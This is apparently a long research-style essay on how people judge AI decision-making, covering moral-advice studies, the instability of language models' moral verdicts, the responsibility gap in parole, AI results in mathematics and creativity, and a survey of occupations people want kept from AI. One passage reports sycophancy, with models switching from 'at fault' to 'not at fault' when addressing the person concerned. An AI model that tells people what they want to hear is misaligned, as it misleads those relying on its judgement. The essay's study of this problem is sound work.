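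The same people rated the minds and the acceptability at the same time, so anyone who disliked the idea of a parole computer may have rated it low on everything. A better test is to change how much of a mind the machine seems to have. Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe itself as able to feel emotions. Participants then rated its capacity for feeling at 1.95 instead of 1.14, but did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings also unnerves people, which may have cancelled out the benefit. Describing a human officer as more able to think did make him more acceptable, by about half a point, and describing him as more able to feel had about the same effect.

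The aversion to computers making moral decisions remained even when the outcome was good. In one scenario, a child needed a risky operation to avoid paralysis, and the operation succeeded. Participants still rated it less acceptable for a computer to make the decision (2.71) than for a doctor (3.43).

People were more willing to involve the computer when it advised a doctor or when its advantage was obvious. When 100 people chose who should decide about the operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. If the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it if its success rate was 95%. However, this advantage mattered only when participants saw the two options side by side. When others rated only the doctor or only the computer, the higher success rate made no significant difference,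 even though they had read that doctors average 75%.

The experiments included no non-moral decisions for comparison, so the results may reflect a general dislike of machines making important decisions. The parole comparison was also uneven, because a committee that includes representatives of the community can claim to speak for it, which a supercomputer cannot do however well it thinks. Few participants in 2018 would have discussed a moral problem with a machine, as many people now do.

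### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Once language models could write moral advice, researchers could ask people to judge actual examples instead of the idea of AI advice. In an early comparison, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's explanations above the human ones. The human writers were undergraduates, though, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's style.

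Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral problems in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o's and Appiah's ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

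Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of these columns in training. They used the older GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. Their raters included a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, because laypeople might miss subtle flaws.

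Participants who didn't know the source of the advice chose the AI's as more useful 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time and business students 51.3%, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Only 11 experts took part, too few to show that GPT-4's advice was as good as Appiah's, but their choices make it unlikely that the advice was full of mistakes a professional would spot at once.

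In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew:

| What participants saw | Chose AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The 27.4% and 46.8% figures come from different questions, so the increase doesn't necessarily show that people change their minds once they see good advice. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, while the others said which advice was more useful. Someone could reasonably find the AI's answer more useful and still want to ask a person. The difference between the last two rows is more reliable because those groups answered the same question about the same texts. The label lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points, so most of the reluctance people express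 in advance does not come from a low opinion of the advice itself.

Seeing the advice made people less likely to choose AI for some dilemmas, which tended to be less emotional, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader what to do, while the AI's advice was more abstract. A parole board needs more than abstract advice because it has to either release a prisoner or keep him in prison.

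### Why a high rating does not show that advice is right

Researchers can check highly rated medical advice against whether the patients recovered, but they have no comparable check for moral advice. The participants in these experiments rated how useful, thoughtful or correct the advice seemed to them, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings combine the substance of the advice with how well it was written. The same is true of the ratings Appiah's advice received, and the popularity of a column doesn't show that its advice is right.

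An AI's agreement with an expert doesn't show that its moral judgement is right, because experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a trainer's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict its own trainer's verdicts. Majority opinion has a similar weakness. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the verdicts of people and AI models, uses the majority's answer only as a point of comparison. It also records the reasons given, since two judges can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

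Raters can also share the model's faults. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models had this bias more strongly. In a parole case, keeping the man in prison can feel like doing nothing, although four more years inside is a serious harm if he was safe to release. Raters with the same bias would think it sensible to recommend denying him parole.

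Unlike people, the models were also biased towards answering either "yes" or "no", so the wording of a question could affect their advice. A reader of a single piece of advice cannot notice this without seeing how the model would have answered if the question had been worded the other way round. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that good ratings for a model's advice do not mean it "is actually more sound".

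### Verdicts that change with the wording

Consistency is easier to test than correctness because the test needs no answer key. If a model recommends release when "release" is listed first and refusal when it is listed second, the order of the options has changed its recommendation. At least one of the two recommendations is wrong, unless the options are about equally good. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral views did not hold up.

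Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for moral reasons. They tested a minimal condition for competence. A judge who weighs wrongs against each other must be able to rank them, and a ranking requires transitivity:

$$x \succeq y \ \text{ and } \ y \succeq z \ \Rightarrow \ x \succeq z$$

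Here $x \succeq y$ means that $x$ is at least as wrong as $y$. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than cruelty, its answers don't fit any ranking. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and DeepSeek, chose the worse wrong in each of a series of pairs. The pairs came in six levels of severity, each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the models.

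The model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 of those did every choice have a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the way the model departed from one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst wrong in Grok's ranking to nearly the least serious.

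When Wasson and colleagues averaged all of a model's answers, the inconsistency disappeared. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking with physical harm at the top, much as most people do, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A test that reports averages can therefore make a model look principled when its single decisions, like the one a prisoner gets, are not.

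The models had to answer at once, without the step-by-step reasoning that current systems usually do first. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), who also examined models that reason at length, report in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that this reasoning made verdicts only slightly more stable. People's moral choices also change with order and framing. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels, so later models may do better.

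In the main experiment, four models judged 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models saw each dispute in its original form and in several rewritten ones. Changing trivial details altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as change when a model judges the same text again. Telling the same story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. For parole, this suggests that a prisoner's own letter and a caseworker's summary could lead to different recommendations even if they contain the same facts. This could be unfair to a prisoner who writes badly or whose caseworker is in a hurry.

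How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. A model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in only 35.7% of cases. This figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because one set of instructions let the model answer freely, and another model then sorted the answers into five categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66% of a sample, but on 89% when they just had to say whether the narrator was to blame.

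Models also tend to side with the person they are talking to. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' verdicts on a person's conduct with what they told that person directly. GPT-5 switched from "at fault" to "not at fault" at a rate of 40.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 27.7%, the lowest rate of the seven. A parole system might therefore be too lenient or too harsh depending on whether it interviewed the prisoner or the victim.

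Training can remove some of the inconsistency without improving the judgement, since even a system that refused every application would be consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for its own moral arguments. Reversing the options then changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But the model still sided with whoever told the story about as often as before, and it became slightly more willing to accept the user's framing.

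Model updates cause another kind of inconsistency. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total good and less to individual rights. A prisoner's chances of parole could therefore change because a software company released a new model, even if no one at the parole agency had decided to be stricter.

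None of this shows that a parole board would do better. Boards are inconsistent too, and nobody can run the same case past a board a thousand times to measure how much. An agency can test an AI system this way before using it, which is a real advantage, but only if the agency does the testing. Without it, the agency may apply the same hidden fault to every prisoner in the state.

### The responsibility gap

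Suppose that AI passed all these tests and reached defensible verdicts for good reasons. Many people would still want a person to decide about parole, and one argument for this doesn't depend on how well the machine performs:

1. If a decision can do someone serious harm, there must be somebody to blame if it is made badly.
2. A machine can't be that somebody.
3. So a person must make the decision.

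The first premise requires only that somebody would deserve blame if a board's decision were careless or prejudiced. Nobody need be to blame if the board releases a man for good reasons and he still goes on to do harm. The prospect of blame makes people take care, and those who are harmed have someone to confront. Accountability also helps predict which jobs the public would let AI do.

Blame also has a drawback that the argument leaves out. Parole board members can be blamed when a prisoner they release kills someone, but nobody finds out when they keep a man in prison who would have been harmless. Members who worry about blame therefore have a reason to refuse too many people, and a decision-maker with no career to protect might treat prisoners more fairly.

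The second premise is plausible for current AI. An agency can switch off or retrain a faulty system, but this is closer to replacing a car's brakes than to punishing a driver. People may blame machines anyway. The Neuroscience News article *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* reports on a paper by Bigman, Gray and others about how people hold robots responsible. An organisation could benefit from misplaced blame by telling the public that "the algorithm" had failed.

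Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody except the decision-maker can deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, gave a reason to believe this. A machine that learns can behave in ways its makers and operators could not predict or control, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they could not control.

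But an official who chooses to let an unpredictable system decide who leaves prison can't defend that choice by saying the system was unpredictable, any more than the owner of a dangerous dog can. There is a responsibility gap only when everyone involved took reasonable care, tested the system properly and still could not have foreseen the mistake, and a human parole board can also be wrong without anyone being to blame.

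### Holding the organisation liable

The usual reply to the argument is that the organisation using the AI can be liable for the AI's mistakes. Courts already make employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work, often without deciding that the employer did anything wrong. Unlike a junior employee, an organisation can afford compensation and can fix or withdraw a system.

However, an agency can pay for a mistake without explaining it. The shopkeeper's family might receive a cheque and still not know why the man was released. To tell them, the agency would need a record of the system's inputs and recommendation, a way to test which facts affected that recommendation, and an official whose job is to explain the result in public. A rich organisation might also find it cheaper to pay for a few disasters each year than to prevent them.

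Financial compensation is an especially poor means of accountability for parole decisions. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the parents of a fifteen-year-old girl sued state officials after a parolee murdered her. The US Supreme Court upheld a California law that protected officials from liability for parole decisions. A human parole board there is accountable to the public and its superiors, if to anyone, and an agency that replaced the board with software would need another way to provide that accountability.

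The reply therefore rebuts the conclusion that a person must decide every case, but not the more modest requirement that an identifiable person answer for using the system and be able to explain what it did. This may well be enough for a parking fine. A prisoner could reasonably also want to put his case to someone who has the power to release him and who will have to live with having refused.

### Signing without judging

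An agency could try to satisfy everyone by having a board member sign each of the system's recommendations. Suppose she gets 90 files a day and works six hours without a break. She has four minutes for each file, which is not enough to read a prisoner's record, let alone his letter and the victims' statements, so she signs nearly everything.

This arrangement formally meets the argument's requirements, since a person makes the decision and can be blamed for it, but it defeats the purpose of having her there. She deserves the blame if she had time to read the files and didn't. But if the agency set a pace too fast for that, most of the blame belongs to its managers, and her main function is to take it for them.

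A person really makes a decision only if she can see the evidence, has time to consider it, and can disagree with the system without getting into trouble. She should also be able to give her own reasons. The agency could check this by asking her, a day later, why she released one man and refused another. If she can only repeat the system's explanation, she probably didn't make the decision herself. She would be especially dependent on the system if she read its summary instead of the file, because the way a case is described can greatly affect the verdict.

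The participants who wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice presumably imagined a doctor who would think about the advice. Whether real reviewers do this, and whether they catch errors, is a factual question that can't be settled by arguing about responsibility. An agency that won't pay for enough of its board members' time would be more honest if it admitted that the system decides and named the official responsible for it.

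## Novel judgement and creative work

In one month, an aerospace engineer might write up a messy test, design a lighter bracket, investigate a valve that has jammed in a way nobody has seen before, and argue that the company should work on quieter engines instead of faster ones. The engineer could rate all four tasks high on novelty demand, because no standard procedure covers them. But they are novel in different senses:

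- **Not routine:** nobody can write out the rules for doing the task, as with the test report.
- **Original:** the task has to produce something that didn't exist before, such as the bracket.
- **Unprecedented:** the situation is new, so no earlier case shows what to do, as with the valve.
- **Problem choice:** somebody has to decide what is worth working on, as with the engines.

An unfamiliar situation and an original response can each occur without the other. A designer may draw an original logo for a familiar kind of client, and an engineer may fix an unprecedented fault by fitting a spare valve.

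### Why all four seemed safe from machines

The older frameworks treated non-routine and original work as safe from automation because no programmer could write instructions for it. Machine learning removed the need for written instructions but requires examples to learn from, so unprecedented situations still seemed out of reach. Choosing which problems to work on seemed especially safe because software works towards whatever goal its user sets.

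Many people also assumed that a system trained on existing work could only rearrange it. Research mathematics is a good test of that assumption because open problems have no published solutions.

### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, the AI experts surveyed by Shao and colleagues placed only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, mainly at H5, the highest level of human involvement. Elsewhere, they tended to ask for less human involvement when results were easy to verify. Mathematics was an odd choice for H5 by that standard, since a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean.

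The rating for mathematicians went out of date in less than two years. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluids, and in October it released results on 372 open problems at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

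The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes below $x$ and $\text{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of that number, then, ignoring smaller factors, the hypothesis implies

$$|\pi(x) - \text{Li}(x)| \lesssim x^{1/2}$$

One of OpenAI's October results had already proved a weaker version with $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, that limits the error to about a hundred trillion, compared with about a hundred million under the full hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving the weaker result without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof followed within seven weeks.

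djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The analysis also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would refute Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, and a computer can search for one without understanding much. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 October results.

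In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he worked on a combination of two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The October results needed much less guidance. OpenAI told reporters that most of them came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, writes that a link to the problem statement and a wait of an hour or two should be enough.

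### Whether AI's mathematics is original

There is some truth in the objection that these proofs only recombine what people had already written. Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, and Roman Sauer recognised his own favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Sauer nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He also repeated an old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they use again and again. If Sauer's work counts as original when he applies a known technique where nobody had thought to use it, AI's should too.

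Other results look less like recombination. Dana Moshkovitz is one of the computer scientists who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result answered a question about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson had helped pose in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected, so a system that only repeated common opinion would have got it wrong.

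So work can be automated even if it is non-routine or original. It is less clear what the results imply about unprecedented situations. Every open problem is unprecedented in that nobody has solved it, but the rules for a valid proof are known in advance and don't change, whereas the engineer with the jammed valve doesn't know which facts matter.

### Product ideas, jokes and music

Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to measure creativity by asking people what they think. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared business students' and GPT-4's ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. The students wrote their ideas in 2021, and GPT-4 generated its ideas in 2023. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from the instructions the students had received, and half from a prompt that added six successful earlier ideas.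 College-age Americans then rated all 400 ideas without knowing their source.

| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity to others in the set | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

An AI idea was seven times as likely as a student's to be among the 40 highest-rated. More persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain this, because having AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style made no significant difference to their ratings. However, the raters only said what they might buy, and nobody made or sold the products. The students were also not professional designers.

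The difference in novelty was small. Students and AI produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. AI's main weakness was that its ideas resembled one another much more than the students' did. Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern in every comparison when they reanalysed data from three other studies. If ten companies each ask the same model for a new product, each may get a good idea, but several may get almost the same one.

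Some later models produced more diverse ideas. On a diversity measure where the students scored 0.773, the original GPT-4 scored 0.585 and a 2024 version scored 0.756. But a reasoning model from January 2025 scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. Combined ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. The newest model tested dates from February 2025, so these figures probably don't describe the systems of late 2026.

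Results for entertainment are similar. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones, although the study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. They also cite a 2025 study in which listeners found AI-generated music more arousing and human music more familiar, the reverse of what one would expect from the rearrangement theory.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

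An idea can impress a reader and then fail in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out language technology projects proposed by either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from a preferred topic and spent about 100 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the finished work without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed the idea.

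| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores are out of 10. The AI ideas started well ahead of the human ideas and ended slightly behind, and their scores fell significantly more on each of these measures. This shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas when they saw only the proposals. The final difference between AI and human ideas was not significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

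This result should make people cautious about the product ideas, which nobody carried out. But in mathematics, AI's ideas have since held up well. A proof is both an idea and its execution, so it can't turn out worse when someone later carries it out. People have also built on the results. One week after OpenAI's unit distance result, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports.

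### Choosing what to work on

As AI gets better at solving problems, people often say that humans will choose which ones to work on. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a human researcher works on a problem as part of a wider programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas." Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who studies computing, expected mathematicians to put more effort into setting directions and judging which ideas are deep.

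Choosing and framing a problem can take a lot of work. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could solve it, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis describes one of his own best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right, because most of the originality was in setting up the question. In the product study, one of the best ways to increase the variety of AI's ideas was to have it find new solutions to needs that students had identified.

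But choosing a problem well depends partly on guessing which ones can be solved, and this matters less when attempts are cheap. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. A company that can try every problem doesn't have to choose as carefully as a doctoral student who has four years to work on one.

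Choosing between goals is harder. Suppose a drug company can afford one research programme and must choose between a rare disease that kills children and a common form of back pain. AI could estimate each programme's chance of success, cost and number of patients, perhaps better than the directors could. But the estimates wouldn't settle whether saving a few children's lives should come before relieving pain for millions of adults. That judgement is more moral than novel. The case for giving it to people rests on who has to answer for it and live with the result, since nothing suggests that AI couldn't propose a sensible research agenda.

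### Taste

If AI can produce a thousand product ideas in an afternoon, someone has to choose among them, so a person with good taste might seem more valuable than before.

The evidence on whether taste can predict what will work is discouraging. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, experts' scores for the proposals correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished projects. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting than the others once finished. The reviewers were experienced researchers judging work in their own field, so an employer has little reason to assume that a manager's instinct about a list of ideas is any better.

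In the arts, taste can also mean backing something that people don't yet like. In 1913, the impresario Sergei Diaghilev staged Stravinsky's ballet *The Rite of Spring* in Paris, and part of the audience jeered throughout. A system that chose ballets by predicting what Parisian audiences would like would have rejected it. The product study showed a similar bias. The students' ideas drew less interest from buyers the less they resembled anything the AI had proposed, so choosing by purchase intent would remove most of the most unusual ideas.

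This is a good argument against choosing everything by predicted popularity, but people do that too, and somebody could instruct an AI system to back unusual work. We also hear little about the impresarios who backed something strange and lost their money. Unlike a recommendation system, Diaghilev had a reputation and a theatre to risk on his judgement.

### The jammed valve

Now suppose the valve is on a rocket's upper stage. It worked on forty flights and jammed on the forty-first, shortly after a sensor recorded a slight drop in temperature. Ice, a worn seal or a faulty sensor could each explain the reading. The next launch carries a crew, and every realistic test destroys an engine.

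AI could help the engineers by listing more explanations than a tired team would think of and calculating what each sensor should have shown under each one. It loses its advantage in telling which explanation is right, because the engineers can't try thousands of explanations and keep the ones that pass. In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 of 4,000 problems without doing any harm, because nobody relies on a missing proof, and a program could check every step of many of the successes. Even so, the company withdrew three of the released proofs within days.

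Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". The valve does not meet that condition until someone pays for the tests. The failure of the H5 rating for mathematicians is therefore weak evidence that experts were wrong in 2025 to give the same rating to aerospace engineers, the only other occupation they placed at H5.

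However, the human engineer hasn't seen this failure before either. Her main advantage may be access to facts. She can pick up the part, notice that it smells of the wrong lubricant, and ring a supplier who mentions changing a coating in the spring. An AI agent with a camera and permission to contact the supplier could discover some of this, so the advantage might not last. The company could measure the remaining advantage by giving an AI system the early evidence from real investigations that finished after its training and comparing its first guesses with the investigators'. If the AI did as well, the novelty of the failure would be a weak reason to require that an engineer lead the diagnosis. Deciding whether the crew should fly would still raise the questions about responsibility.

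### The argument from authorship

Some works matter partly because of who made them. A war memoir is worth reading partly because its author was there, and a song about a dead brother means something different if the singer never had a brother. AI has not lived through a war or lost anyone, so according to the argument from authorship it cannot produce works of this kind, even if no reader could tell its work from a person's.

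The argument is sound for the memoir, because a memoir claims to be true, but it doesn't apply to mathematics, since whether the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't depend on whether Claude helps prove it. Most of what artists sell falls between these cases. Readers of a detective novel may like knowing that a person devised the plot, but if AI devised it, few would feel cheated the way readers of a false memoir would. As with sympathetic messages, people may value such a work less once they learn that AI wrote it, which would give publishers a commercial reason not to disclose it.

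It is also hard to say how much a person must do to be the author. A widow who wants a poem for her husband's funeral might give AI forty memories of him, reject nine versions and change the last line herself. The memories and the final choice are hers, but AI wrote most of the words. The poem seems more hers than a card from a shop but less hers than a poem she wrote alone. The same uncertainty affects prize money. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news page, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who should get its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because its rules predate AI.

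Authors also explain what they have done, which matters even in mathematics. Bessis's essay opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, some of AI's results are unfinished. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI's help. But when she asked an OpenAI model to state two of the paper's key claims clearly, it pieced them together from scattered passages. Better models seem able to correct poor exposition, but no model could have been in the war.

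### Artists, audiences and buyers

Workers in arts, design and media were unusually reluctant to automate their tasks in the Stanford survey. Good AI output might not change their minds, because they may have objections unrelated to quality. An illustrator may enjoy drawing and not want to give it up to a machine, even one that draws well. She may also want to express something of her own through her pictures. She may expect to lose commissions, or resent competing with a system trained on her work without her permission.

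Some mathematicians have reacted similarly. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that the group had given no reason why leaving the problems alone would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that anyone is entitled to try to solve them.

The reply is convincing for mathematics, but the comparison with art is imperfect. As djbinder points out, a theorem stays proved, so AI can use up a problem that somebody had hoped to solve. Professional Go players, by contrast, can keep playing each other however strong the machines become. Art is closer to Go, because AI's pictures of a harbour don't stop anyone from painting it. They may stop the painter from earning a living from it, though, so the strongest part of the artists' objection is about income.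 Grants or commissions could address that without keeping AI's pictures from people who want them.

Buyers' interests depend on what they are buying. A small clinic that needs drawings to show parents how a child's inhaler works may not be able to pay an illustrator. If AI's drawings are clear and correct, the parents gain a lot and lose nothing they care about. But if a publisher puts an illustrator's name on a picture book that AI drew, it misleads some buyers who chose the book because of her. They have good reason to complain, and honest labelling would fix the problem.

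The interests of audiences and artists overlap most on variety. Each publisher may get a more appealing cover by asking AI for one, but the covers in a bookshop become harder to tell apart. The product study suggests that using several companies' models would help, but no single publisher has much reason to do this for the sake of variety across the whole shop. Paying some people to work without AI would be another way to keep unusual work in circulation, including work that hardly anyone wants to buy at first.

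## Which jobs the public wants kept from AI

Harvard Business School researchers Friis and Riley asked 2,357 US adults which of 940 occupations AI should take over. Their working paper, *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), distinguishes performance-based objections, which disappear if AI does the job better and more cheaply, from principle-based objections, which remain however well AI does it.

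### A survey of 940 occupations

According to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) for a university seminar in New Zealand, each participant rated ten randomly chosen occupations, so each occupation got about 25 ratings. Participants read the official O*NET title and description, then said whether today's AI should help workers with the job's core tasks and whether it should do those tasks entirely. They then answered the same questions about better and cheaper AI.

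| | Today's AI | Better and cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with majority support for automation | 30.0% | 58.3% |
| Respondents in favour of AI helping workers | 94% | almost 96% |

The figures on AI as an assistant come from *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the research. Hardly anyone objects to AI helping workers, so the disagreement is almost entirely about whether it should replace them.

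The percentages in the first row are shares of occupations, not of workers. An occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions, so the 58% figure doesn't mean Americans would let AI take 58% of jobs.

### The moral repugnance scale

Friis and Riley define moral repugnance as the judgement that using AI in a role is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. They measured it with seven statements about each occupation and averaged the responses into a score from 1 to 7. One statement was "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another was about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was used in the job.

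The statement about betrayal is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how AI is used. A churchgoer might feel betrayed by an AI priest but not by a priest who used AI to find a Bible verse.

The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces ten of the scores:

| Occupation | Score | Occupation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
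| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Friis and Riley classified each occupation by comparing its average rating with 4, the neutral midpoint. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average to show how far it might be off, since so few people rated each job. If the whole interval was above 4, they called automating the occupation morally repugnant, and if it was all below 4, morally permissible. If the interval included 4, they called the occupation morally ambivalent. About 12% of occupations fell into the morally repugnant category.

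The rule is strict with only 25 ratings per occupation. If an occupation's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the interval extends about 0.8 points either side of the average. The occupation then needs an average of about 4.8 to count as repugnant. One that averages 4.6 counts as ambivalent, even though its raters lean towards finding automation wrong. The 12% therefore includes only the clear cases, and a survey with more raters would probably classify more occupations as repugnant.

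### The other 30%

Automation by superior AI has majority support in 58.3% of occupations, which leaves 41.7%, or about 392, without it. Only 12%, or about 113, are considered repugnant to automate. Even if all of those are among the 392, about 279 occupations, or 30% of the total, lack majority support for another reason.

It is hard to accept Friis and Riley's conclusion that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about performance. About 658 occupations lacked majority support with today's AI, and 392 still lacked it when raters imagined better and cheaper AI. That means about 60% of the resisted occupations did not gain a majority. Support may well have risen in those occupations too, for example from a fifth of raters to just under half. But if performance were the only problem, imagining an AI that outperforms people should have removed the resistance.

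Some of the 279 occupations may be included only by chance. With 25 raters, 12 supporters make 48% and 13 make 52%, so one person's answer can decide whether an occupation has majority support. An occupation can also lack majority support without being repugnant on average. If 8 raters consider AI in the job wrong, 6 have practical worries and 11 are in favour, support is 44%, but most raters have no moral objection.

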